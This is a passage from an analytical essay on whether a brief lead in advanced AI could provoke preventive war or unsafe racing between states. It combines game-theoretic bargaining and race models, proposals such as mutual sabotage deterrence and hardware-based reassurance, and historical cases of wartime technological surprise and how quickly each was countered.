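A leader with a temporary advantage is also a declining state, because its chance of winning will fall when the rival catches up. Suppose an AI breakthrough gives it a 90 per cent chance of victory today, but the rival will catch up tomorrow and make the odds even. Then *d* is 0.4, *e* is close to zero, and the leader has a reason to fight if the combined costs of war are less than 0.4. Powell describes the general form of this temptation, in which a side that is briefly strong uses its power to lock in a good outcome.

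The rival can also work this out, so it has a reason to act before the breakthrough arrives. A temporary lead can therefore create two dangerous moments, one just before the leader gets the capability and one just before it loses its advantage. A shorter lead brings these moments closer together and leaves less time for talks. If the leader's advantage fails the timing test, the leader gains nothing by attacking, although the rival may not know that.

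The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also uses Fearon's two mechanisms, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The post calls this pre-emptive war, but a war over a future shift in power is preventive, and the two need different remedies. Proof that no attack is imminent can reassure a government that fears an immediate strike, but it doesn't address the fear of becoming weaker later.

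### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two states that both prefer peace might still attack each other. He called the problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side is afraid because it knows the other is afraid.

In a simple game that illustrates the logic, two states each choose whether to wait or attack without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

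| | The other waits | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | −10 |
| **Attack** | 8 | 0 |

If each state trusts the other to wait, both wait, since 10 is better than 8. If each expects an attack, both attack, since 0 is better than −10. What matters is how likely an attack seems. If the other side attacks with probability *q*, then:

expected payoff from waiting = 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q
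expected payoff from attacking = 8(1 − q) + 0q = 8 − 8q

Attacking is the better choice when 8 − 8*q* is greater than 10 − 20*q*, that is, when *q* is greater than 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

Small fears can add up to give a government that wants peace a reason to strike first. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has already decided on war and, if the rival hasn't, a 10 per cent chance that fear will make it attack anyway. The total chance of an attack is then 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the rival guesses that the government now has a reason to strike, its own fear grows.

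Forces that survive a surprise attack make the game much safer. Suppose submarines or well-hidden missiles raise the victim's payoff from −10 to −2. The expected payoff from waiting becomes 10 − 12*q*, and attacking has the higher expected payoff only if *q* is greater than 1/2. A government that put the chance of attack at 19 per cent would now wait.

Fearon doubts that two states would get stuck in this way, because he thinks they could talk and agree to wait if both prefer peace. He also cites Powell's earlier argument that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. Talking may not be enough in this game, though. A state that plans to attack gets 8 if the other side waits and 0 if it doesn't, so it would also promise peace. Something would still have to start the fear, such as a false alarm or real doubt about whether the other side prefers peace.

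If striking first were worth 12 instead of 8, each side would attack whatever it expected the other to do. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. For states, he shows that no peaceful deal can hold if:

chance of winning by striking first − chance of winning when struck first > combined war costs

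If a state would win 65 per cent of the time by striking first and 45 per cent of the time when struck first, the first-strike advantage is 20 percentage points. If the two sides' combined costs of war were 15 per cent of the value of the disputed stake, they would be too low to keep the peace. Powell treats the first-strike advantage as another sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

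Fearon didn't find leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when many of them exaggerated the benefits of attacking first. They had lived at peace with the same weapons until then, and they worried about the military advantage of speed only late in the crisis. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make war more likely indirectly, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. Some offensive technologies might even discourage war by making total victory and total defeat both more likely, since a government that cares most about survival may then become more cautious.

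### AI races and the temptation to cut corners

In race models, each contestant can move faster by taking less care over safety, and the danger comes from this rather than from contestants attacking each other. The best-known race model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, extends their approach to a choice between racing and a moratorium.

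In a simplified version of the earlier model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *v*, where *v* is the winner's advantage.

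Suppose the second team is behind by a capability gap *g*, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. The second team can just overtake by dropping its own safety level slightly below s − g, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − g. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − v). Overtaking is better when:

s > g / v

So the leader can protect its position only by keeping its safety level at or below g / v. With a gap of g = 0.5 and a winner-takes-all prize (v = 1), the maximum is 0.5. With a gap of 0.1, it falls to 0.1. If losing is only half as bad (v = 0.5), the maximum at that smaller gap doubles to 0.2. These numbers show why a close race and a large prize encourage risk-taking, but they aren't forecasts of catastrophe, because the scale is arbitrary.

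More teams generally make the race closer. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams, a sixth with five and an eleventh with ten. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also increase the danger. A team that learns it is level with its rival knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, so it has more reason to make that cut than a team that doesn't know where it stands.

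This does not necessarily contradict Debs and Monteiro, for whom better information about a rival's arming helps prevent war, because the two models concern different information. Knowing that a rival has no dangerous project removes a reason to attack it, while knowing that it is a week behind on a similar project may be a reason to skip the last week of testing.

In a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or pause. The researchers assume that a state that races and wins runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and they allow for losing control of a superintelligence to be worse than losing the race. The result depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

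For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds. Cost is measured relative to the value of a safe win, so a cost of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

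Between the two thresholds, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it doesn't. This has the same structure as Schelling's problem. A pause is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when greater uncertainty makes a state less sure that racing would bring victory.

A moderate lead can make a pause harder to agree on. With a cost of 2, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, two equal states can sustain a pause if they trust each other. If one of them has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, the state behind will race even if the leader pauses, and the leader will then race as well. If the leader's chance is 88 per cent, it will pause even though the other state races. The state behind is harder to persuade because, in this model, a mutual pause doesn't freeze the contest, and the leader would probably go on to win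 safely.

The claim that a lead of hours could be decisive is a claim about the size of the winner's advantage, which depends partly on how quickly winning the race turns into military power. If a day's lead brought world domination, the advantage would be close to 1 even for evenly matched states. If fielding the resulting weapons took months and the rival caught up meanwhile, the advantage would be much smaller and racing would be less attractive. The model takes the advantage as given, so it isn't evidence that the advantage is large. It also ends the race when one state succeeds, so it leaves out the possibility that the loser builds its own superintelligence a week later.

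### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, so it wouldn't make one. They think sabotage is already easy enough that the major powers are in this situation.

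Their ladder of responses starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes on those sites, and finally wider hostilities. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles but not from insiders or hackers. They estimate that it would also take three to five times as long to build and push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

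The threat of sabotage is supposed to work because it doesn't require governments to trust each other. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, it would deter a state from starting a project that its rivals could see and stop. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side to publicise its willingness to sabotage, build large data centres away from cities and accept inspections.

Detection is the weak point, because governments would have to recognise in time that a data centre was part of a bid for dominance and not just running ordinary AI services. If a project needed two days to go from a worrying result to a decisive capability, a rival that needed a week to find out and respond couldn't deter it. The rival would have to act earlier, when the evidence was weaker. A fast takeoff therefore makes sabotage seem more urgent and mistakes more likely.

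If sabotage costs less than war, less suspicion is needed to justify it. In the earlier example, war costs of 0.2 gave a threshold of two-thirds. If sabotage cost only 0.02 and reliably prevented the same 30-point loss, the threshold would fall to 7 per cent. A one-in-ten risk that the sabotage led to a war that destroyed everything at stake would raise it to 40 per cent. The case for sabotage thus depends heavily on whether the other side would retaliate.

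Hendrycks and colleagues think clear rules about escalation could contain that risk. They also list deniability as an advantage of covert sabotage, since training runs often fail for innocent reasons. But secrecy weakens the deterrent. If a government can't tell sabotage from a software fault, it may not learn that its rival is willing to act, or it may blame its rival for an ordinary accident.

Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would stop a determined project. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to prevent apparently harmless activity. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

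The stand-off would also cost money every year. Powell describes another route to war, in which a state fights because deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it once. Permanent spying on every large data centre could become that expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the stand-off to last for decades and expect states to use the time to agree on verification.

### Reassuring a rival

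Reassurance is a direct response to the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the means. Their reason is American self-interest, since even a war that the United States would probably win could be extremely damaging to it.

Two problems may make it hard to trust a state's promise not to dominate others. The "power shift problem" is that a state may not feel bound by its promise once it becomes far stronger. Breaking a public promise usually damages a government's reputation, but a government that expects to dominate the others may not care much what they think. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. A new president may not share the last one's aims, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination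 looks possible.

Patell and Guest divide the remedies into costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees". A costly signal makes a promise more believable because the state must give something up to make the promise or to break it. A foreclosure guarantee makes an attack on other states' survival very difficult or impossible, so it doesn't depend on good intentions. These guarantees are more convincing in principle but harder to design, and some that Patell and Guest consider rely on technology that doesn't exist yet.

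*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines one possible tool, a small processor inside each AI chip that could let others verify claims about what the chip has done and will do. Rival states might fear a hidden back door, so each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips. States would have to set up production controls and chip tracking well before a sudden breakthrough, because nobody could install this system in a few days.

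Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent sabotage. Patell and Guest point out that foreign leaders will probably be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use it against them. Suppose a foreign government puts the chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. The combined chance is 10 per cent. In the earlier example, that would be enough to justify sabotage that requires few resources and carries no risk of escalation. If reassurance halves the last estimate to 20 per cent, the combined chance falls to 5 per cent, which is too low to justify the sabotage.

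A short lead also makes the American promise of restraint easier to keep. If other countries expect to catch up within a few months, they need to believe the promise only until then. But a short lead tempts the leader to act quickly, and the bargaining models alone can't show which effect is stronger.

### The calming effect of disbelief

A government won't fight to prevent something it considers impossible. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has built it, and that this may reduce the risk of preventive war. In the two-period model, such leaders either expect a small shift in power or think a large one very unlikely.

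Rendall and colleagues warn that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. The complacency also might not last. They think states would be especially likely to take great risks if it became obvious that a rival's AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders who had ignored the possibility for years would then have very little time to negotiate.

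Disbelief isn't universal either. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such language may persuade foreign governments that American leaders expect a decisive advantage within days, though it doesn't prove that they do. Patell and Guest describe wide disagreement among researchers about the risk of preventive conflict, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end of the estimates and Burdette and colleagues at RAND near the low end.

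### When a race becomes unstable

The models point to several sources of instability, and any one of them can be enough:

- **Preventive war:** one side expects a loss of power that is larger than the cost of fighting, and too little time remains for its rival to compensate it.
- **Pre-emption:** forces are so vulnerable that even a modest chance of being attacked makes it worth striking first.
- **Sabotage by mistake:** a state can disable a suspected project cheaply, can't verify what the project is for, and doesn't expect serious retaliation.
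- **Unsafe racing:** the competitors are close, each thinks that second place is nearly worthless, and neither is sufficiently afraid of losing control.

None of these models requires a lead measured in hours. A shift in power expected within a year can be fast enough to prevent a deal, and competitors can cut corners over a lead of months. A lead of hours matters mainly because it leaves so little time to respond to a warning. Leaders with a month can investigate an alarm, inspect a suspicious site or offer concessions, but leaders with an afternoon have to act on what they already believe about the other side. Because these models assume that everyone calculates correctly, laboratory experiments and simulated crises are needed to study how people actually behave under such pressure.

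## Case histories: wartime surprises and how soon they were countered

Wars test short leads more directly, because one side often fields a new weapon before the other has it. Historians can usually date the first use to the day, and often the other side's response as well. Unless otherwise noted, leads in this section are fielding leads, measured from one side's first use of a weapon to the other's.

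### Ironclads at Hampton Roads, 1862

On 8 March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* attacked the wooden warships of the Union blockade at Hampton Roads. The American Battlefield Trust's *Hampton Roads* describes how the Confederates had built the ship from a burnt Union frigate. They raised the hull from a river, restored the engines, and added a 1,500-pound ram and an iron-covered citadel with ten guns. By nightfall the *Virginia* had destroyed two warships, and a third was aground.

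The Union's ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived that night. The next morning the two ships fought for about four hours, and most of their shots bounced off. David A. Norris, writing for Warfare History Network, quotes a Confederate lieutenant who said he had stopped firing because he could do about as much damage by snapping his thumb. According to NOAA's *Battle of Hampton Roads*, a shot temporarily blinded the *Monitor*'s captain, and the ship pulled away so the crew could inspect the damage. The *Virginia*'s commander thought he had driven it off and took his tired crew home.

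The Union's reply arrived within a day only because work on it had begun months earlier. The navy had ordered the *Monitor* in October 1861, knowing that the Confederates were armouring the captured frigate, and the two ships entered service eight days apart. Neither side had a lead in invention. History of War's *Battle of Hampton Roads, 8-9 March 1862* notes that France had produced the first modern ironclads, armoured gun batteries that other ships had to tow into place.

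The Union had 261 men killed in the two days, but it kept its blockade. The American Battlefield Trust notes that the *Virginia* never fought the *Monitor* again and that a Union army was free to advance towards Richmond. In May the Confederates lost the *Virginia*'s home port and blew up the ship. If the *Monitor* had arrived a month late, the Union might have lost the anchorage and several more ships, but it would still have had far more shipyards and ironworks than the Confederacy.

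On the morning of 9 March, the US secretary of war, Edwin Stanton, expected the *Virginia* to steam up the Potomac and shell Washington, but the ship sat too deep in the water to get there.

### Poison gas, 1915 to 1918

Germany attacked with chlorine near Ypres, in Belgium, five months before Britain first used gas. In *The First Use of Poison Gas at Ypres, 1915*, Humphries and Maker (2007) translate the German official history, whose writers worked from army records that Allied bombing later destroyed. The German writers make excuses about the legality of using gas but are frank about how the attack went.

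At six in the evening on 22 April 1915, German troops opened more than 5,700 cylinders of chlorine along about six kilometres of front. The cloud rolled over two French divisions, and the German infantry followed 15 minutes later. By 6.40 one German division had reached the hills it was meant to take. The Germans captured 1,800 unwounded French soldiers and 51 guns that day, and by evening the Allies had only a weak, broken line north of Ypres.

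The Germans had almost no troops to send through the gap. The army there had asked for an extra division to follow up a success, but the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, had refused. He had few troops to spare, doubted that the gas would work, and didn't want a division to sit idle for weeks waiting for the right wind. He mainly wanted to test the weapon and hide the transfer of troops to the Eastern Front. Unfavorable wind then delayed the attack from dawn until late afternoon, so darkness stopped the advance after a few hours.

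Falkenhayn had some reason to refuse. Generals are reluctant to risk their reserves on a weapon they have never seen work, but the first use that shows them it works also reveals it to the enemy. A government that had held a new capability for only a few hours would face the same problem, because it would have to risk a war on something it had barely tested.

The countermeasure came quickly because chlorine is easy to block. When the Germans released gas again on 24 April, officers told Canadian soldiers to hold wet cloths over their faces, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Hypo Helmet*, and on 3 May the British army issued 30,000 treated cotton pads. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* reports that Britain had sent out over a million simpler respirators in late April, though these gave poor protection in a long attack. On 2 May, by the German account, gas had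 a negligible effect on troops with simple protection, though gusting wind and broken telephone lines also spoiled that attack. Harold Hartley, a British gas officer, later judged that the troops had protection within three weeks.

Britain used chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915. The air was almost still, so some of the gas hung around the British trenches, and it injured more than 2,600 British soldiers in three days. In the long run, though, the wind favoured the Allies, because it usually blew from the west on the Western Front. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German commander, had warned of this before Ypres. Of the 220 or so cloud attacks on that front during the war, Britain launched about 150 and Germany 50.

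Germany had another, much longer lead in gas with mustard gas, which it first fired on 12 July 1917. Britain had no mustard shells of its own until September 1918, 14 months later. The Germans had waited until they had a huge stock, and they fired more than a million shells in the first ten days. Respirators were only a partial countermeasure, because they protected the lungs but the liquid burned skin through clothing. Mustard gas caused about three-quarters of the roughly 160,000 gas cases that British medical stations admitted from July 1917 until the end of the war. Just over 1 per cent of the 160,000 died. The gas exhausted and frightened armies, but it didn't get Germany to Paris, and Germany lost the war soon after its lead ended.

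### The synchronised machine gun, 1915 to 1916

Early in the First World War, a pilot who fired straight ahead risked shooting off his propeller. The French airman Roland Garros fixed metal plates to his propeller to deflect stray bullets. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government history site, the Germans captured him and his aircraft in April 1915. The Dutch designer Anthony Fokker then gave them a better device, a gear that timed the gun to fire between the blades. France's advantage had lasted a few weeks. By the middle of the year, Germany had the lead with a single-winged fighter called the Eindecker.

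Engineers in several countries had worked on such gears before the war, which helps explain why Fokker was so quick. Other countries were also close to a working gear, but Germany was the first to fit it to a useful number of aircraft.

The Eindecker forced the Allies to use many more aircraft for reconnaissance. Weapons and Warfare describes a flight on 7 February 1916 on which 12 aircraft escorted a single British observation plane. But the British kept flying and supplying their armies with information. Germany also limited the Eindecker's effect by initially forbidding its pilots to cross Allied lines, in case an aircraft crashed there and revealed its synchronization gear.

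The Allies beat the Eindecker with aircraft that had no synchronising gear. The French Nieuport 11 carried its gun on the top wing, high enough to fire over the propeller, and could outmanoeuvre the German aircraft. *The War in the Air*, an archived history of the period's fighters, adds three British types with the propeller behind the pilot, which left the nose free for a gun. The Eindecker was obsolete by July 1916, and the German ace Oswald Boelcke called that July and August the blackest days in the history of German military aviation. General Aviation News (2026) also dates the end of the Eindecker's dominance to mid-1916, and notes that France and Britain later fielded synchronised guns too.

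The advantage therefore lasted most of a year, far longer than the one at Ypres. An army can hand out wet cloths in an afternoon, but it needs much longer to build new fighters and train pilots to fly them.

### The magnetic mine, 1939 to 1940

A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when a steel hull overhead disturbs the local magnetic field. The minesweepers of 1939 couldn't clear it because they worked by cutting the cables of floating mines. Germany began using magnetic mines in the first months of the Second World War, and by November its aircraft were dropping them into the Thames estuary.

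Britain had magnetic mines before Germany did. The Engineer's *November 1945 how Britain went on the offensive with magnetic mines* traces the British version back to the First World War. Trench Art's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic Sea Mines* says Britain had a more reliable type in service in 1939. Germany's advantage was that it had more mines and could lay them from the air. Trench Art calls the result nearly disastrous for Britain, which depended on imports by sea.

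On the night of 22 November, sentries at Shoeburyness, on the estuary, saw an aircraft drop a dark object into shallow water. *Fighting the Secret Weapons* says they thought it was a parachutist and waded towards it until the tide forced them back. Soon after midnight the Admiralty summoned a mine expert, Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry, who defused the mine with his team on the mud at low tide on the 23rd. The Australian War Memorial, which dates these events one day later, says the physicist Albert Wood received the fuse and took it apart with two assistants.

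The navy learned from the fuse exactly what it had to prevent. The main remedy was degaussing, in which an electric current runs through a cable around the hull and cancels most of the ship's magnetic field. British scientists had already studied the magnetism of ships for their own mine research. By the spring of 1940 Britain was fitting ships in large numbers, and pairs of minesweepers were towing electrified cables that set the mines off harmlessly.

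Luck shortened the countermeasure time, because a mine landed where the British could take it apart instead of in deep water. Germany also revealed the weapon before it could close every major British port at once. Waiting longer would have allowed a heavier first attack, as with mustard gas, but it would also have given Britain more time to anticipate one. A state with a lead of days can hardly choose to wait, unless its production doubles as quickly as Gubrud imagined.

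### Foil strips and the fear of being copied

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both knew of a cheap way to blind radar but refused to use it. An aircraft drops thousands of metallised strips, each cut to half the wavelength of the enemy's radar, and every bundle returns an echo like that of another aircraft. Britain called the strips "Window", now known as chaff. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that Britain held them back for fear that German bombers would use them against British radar, while Germany rejected them for fear of teaching Britain the idea. The Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* adds that neither country was sure the other knew of the method.

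Britain waited more than a year to use the strips, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*. Arthur Harris, the head of its bomber force, wanted to use them sooner. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* says that tests had shown by early 1943 that they would work very well, but the government didn't permit their use until July.

A simple calculation shows why holding back can make sense. Suppose the strips would save 40 British bombers a month until Germany copied them two months later. After that, they would save only ten a month, while helping German raids do extra damage equal to the loss of 15 bombers a month. If the war had 20 months left, Britain would gain 80 bombers in the first two months and lose the equivalent of 90 over the other 18, so it should wait. If the German bomber force shrank until the extra damage equaled only six bombers a month, Britain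 would gain in both periods and should act at once. These figures are invented, but the reasoning fits what happened. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023) reports that the Allies became less reluctant as their air superiority grew.

Britain first used the strips against Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched* puts the losses at 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent. At the 5 per cent loss rate common at the time, Britain would have lost about 40. Over the next ten days the raids on Hamburg started a firestorm and killed more than 30,000 people. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later wrote that he had warned Hitler that six more such attacks could halt arms production.

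Britain couldn't repeat them, and Harris had not expected a quick decision even at Hamburg. According to the official history *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)*, he told his crews on the eve of the attack that they could not win that battle in a single night. The German air force soon found a way round the strips. Ground controllers had been using radar to guide each fighter to a single bomber. Now, as *Chaff (countermeasure)* describes, fighters gathered over the target and looked for bombers against the fires and searchlights, and some carried receivers that homed in on the bombers' own radar. In three raids on Berlin between 23 August and 4 September, Britain lost 125 aircraft in 1,669 flights, or 7.5 per cent. Berlin was a longer and more dangerous trip than Hamburg, so comparing the losses overstates the German recovery.

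Germany took longer to copy the foil than to adapt to it. Its bombers first dropped foil on the night of 7 October, about 11 weeks after the Hamburg raid. By then Germany had far fewer bombers to protect than Britain did, and the imitation that had long worried the British government did little harm.

O'Dell makes the best case for the importance of such devices in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay for the RAF's journal. He argues that electronic warfare mattered more than anything else in the night bombing campaign, but his own chronology shows that no single device was responsible. Britain's radio navigation system came into full use in March 1942, and by August Germany had jammed it over occupied Europe. After Window, British losses fell sharply, then rose to record levels in early 1944, forcing Harris to withdraw a third of his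 bombers from operations. Britain regained the initiative from April 1944 with a special jamming force, while Germany was running short of fuel and the Allies were about to invade France. O'Dell describes an ability to keep producing new measures for years rather than a lead on one night.

Germany made the same calculation about a sea mine it had developed, which responded to the change in water pressure under a passing ship and was extremely hard to sweep. It held the mine back until the Normandy landings of June 1944, for fear that Britain would recover one and lay copies in the Baltic. A leader that holds back a weapon this way uses up its own lead. The fear is strongest where copying is easy, which suggests that states will hesitate most over the weapons that give them the shortest advantage.

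### France, May and June 1940

In 1940 Germany defeated France, a great power, in six weeks. It attacked in the west on 10 May. Its tanks crossed the River Meuse around Sedan within four days and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June. The defeat changed the balance of power in Europe, and the Allies took four years to return to France in force.

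Germany won this campaign without a secret weapon. It had roughly 2,400 tanks, while the French army alone had more than 3,000, and the best French tanks had thicker armour and heavier guns. Technology did help Germany. Most of its tanks had radios, so commanders could redirect them during a battle, and it had more modern aircraft at the front. France could have bought more radios, but it found it much harder to change how quickly its headquarters made decisions or how it spread its tanks among the infantry.

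The route of the German attack mattered at least as much. The main attack came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, against some of the weakest French divisions. French commanders had expected it to come through the Belgian plain and had sent their strongest forces north to meet it, along with the army that should have been their reserve. When the Germans broke through, France had little left to stop them.

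The French found a countermeasure less than four weeks after the attack began. By 5 June, troops on the Somme were holding villages and woods as separate strongpoints, with guns that could fire on tanks from every side. This worked well for a day or two. But France had already lost much of its army and was heavily outnumbered, so the countermeasure came too late to save it.

In terms of the timing test, Germany got its political result before the window closed, and the result lasted. It could do this because it shared a land border with France and already had a trained army in place. The Channel protected Britain from the same army. In 1941 German forces won even larger battles in the Soviet Union, but distance, winter and Soviet reserves gave the defenders time to recover.

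### Egypt's air force, 5 June 1967

Israel's air attack on Egypt is the closest thing to a war decided in hours. It began at about 7:45 in the morning, and by midday Israel had destroyed roughly 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of them on the ground. With control of the air, Israeli troops then crossed the Sinai desert and reached the Suez Canal within days. The whole war, which also involved Jordan and Syria, lasted six days.

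Israel's French jets and Egypt's newest Soviet fighters were of similar quality, so Israel had no general lead in aircraft. It did have a bomb that used a rocket to drive itself into a runway before exploding, which trapped aircraft that might otherwise have escaped. The attack would probably have succeeded without this bomb, because the aircraft stood in the open and ordinary cannon fire could set them alight.

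Planning and surprise made the larger difference. Israel had studied the Egyptian bases for years and rehearsed the attack. Its pilots flew in low, beneath Egyptian radar, and arrived after the dawn patrols had landed, while many senior officers were on their way to work. Ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, so a force of around 200 aircraft could fly as many sorties as a much larger one. Geography also helped, because most of the bases were a short flight away and there was nowhere to hide an aircraft in the desert.

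The attack decided the war but settled less of the wider conflict than Israel had hoped. Israel held the Sinai until after the 1979 peace treaty, long after the surprise had passed. But Egypt refused to make peace in 1967. The Soviet Union replaced Egypt's lost aircraft, and Egypt built concrete shelters for the new ones and a belt of anti-aircraft missiles near the canal. When Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, their missiles took the Israeli air force by surprise.

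The case is strong evidence that striking first can matter enormously. It provides much less evidence about the value of inventing something first, because both sides had long had jets, bombs and runways. When unprotected air forces are within an hour's flight of each other, both governments also have good reason for the fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

### The cases side by side

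Each countermeasure time ends with the first response that worked reasonably well. Several are approximate, because armies rarely solve a problem on a single date.

| Surprise and first use | Lead in fielding | Countermeasure time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironclad *Virginia*, 8 March 1862 | 1 day | None found before the *Monitor* matched it | Two ships destroyed; the blockade held |
| Synchronised gun, mid-1915 | Under a year | 7 to 12 months | Costly Allied reconnaissance; no effect on who won |
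| Chlorine, 22 April 1915 | 5 months | 2 days (wet cloths) to 3 weeks (better masks) | Some ground gained; the Allies kept Ypres |
| Mustard gas, 12 July 1917 | 14 months over Britain | Partial only | Heavy casualties; Germany lost the war |
| Magnetic mine, autumn 1939 | About 5 months for mines laid from the air | About 6 months | Serious shipping losses; ports stayed open |
| Foil strips, 24 July 1943 | 11 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks | Hamburg devastated; British losses soon rose again |
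| Armoured breakthrough, 10 May 1940 | None in tanks | Under 4 weeks, but too late | France defeated |
| Air strike on Egypt, 5 June 1967 | None in aircraft | Several years | War won in six days; Egypt attacked again in 1973 |

In these cases, the length of the lead is a poor predictor of the outcome. Germany had its longest lead in mustard gas and still lost the war, while the two attacks that defeated a country, in 1940 and 1967, involved no real lead in the main weapon. Both attackers had a large, trained force ready to move through the gap as soon as it opened, which Germany lacked at Ypres.

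A short lead might still be decisive if the new weapon were more powerful than any in the table. A weapon that did to a whole country what Israel did to Egypt's airfields wouldn't need an army to follow it, and these cases don't rule that out. They do show that the target has to be as exposed as those airfields were, and that the attacker has to know where everything is before it starts.

### Why famous cases are not a sample

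These eight cases are not a random sample, so the six in which countermeasures succeeded don't establish a general success rate. Historians remember the new weapons that had a dramatic first day, which leaves out most of the failures. In autumn 1914, for example, the German army used 3,000 shells filled with an irritant chemical, and the Allies didn't notice, as Humphries and Maker mention in a note. A full list of new weapons would contain many more failures like that, and the typical technological surprise would look weaker than these eight.

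Other omissions bias the table in the opposite direction. A weapon that wins a war quickly leaves the loser no time to counter it, so stories of countermeasures come mostly from long wars between well-matched industrial states. Five of the six new weapons in the table come from the two world wars, and the other comes from a four-year civil war. The table leaves out wars between unequal opponents. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese fighters in a morning and lost fewer than 50 men. Its technological lead was decades long, like the lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The table also leaves out the atomic bomb, because the American monopoly lasted for years.

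In his book *On Flexibility*, the Israeli officer and scholar Meir Finkel chose his cases for a different purpose, to explain why some armies recover from surprise and others don't. StrategyPage's *Book Review* lists among his cases the German responses to chaff and to the Soviet T-34 tank, Israel's response to Arab missiles in 1973, and France in 1940. He counts four recoveries and three failures. According to Israel Defense's *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, he looks for the cause in the flexibility of an army's doctrine, organisation, technology and command. If he is right, how soon a weapon is countered depends as much on the victim as on the weapon. The French army of 1940 and the German air force of 1943 might have taken very different times to counter the same surprise.

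Advantages that the other side never noticed are the hardest to count. During the Second World War, Britain and its allies read a large part of Germany's encrypted radio traffic for about five years, with some interruptions. Germany changed its procedures from time to time but never accepted that the system as a whole had failed, and the public learned about the codebreaking only in the 1970s. The enemy could see every new weapon in the table once it was used, and several left wreckage that an expert could take apart. Codebreaking left no such evidence, so Germany never started work on the countermeasure that would have ended it.

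## Case histories: the American atomic monopoly and other leads of years

For just over four years, only the United States had atomic weapons. It tested its first on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so the American lead in invention lasted 1,505 days. During that time the Soviet Union had no certain defence against an atomic bomb. If short leads can settle the balance of power, this much longer one should have had a good chance of doing so.

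### From two bombs to a usable arsenal

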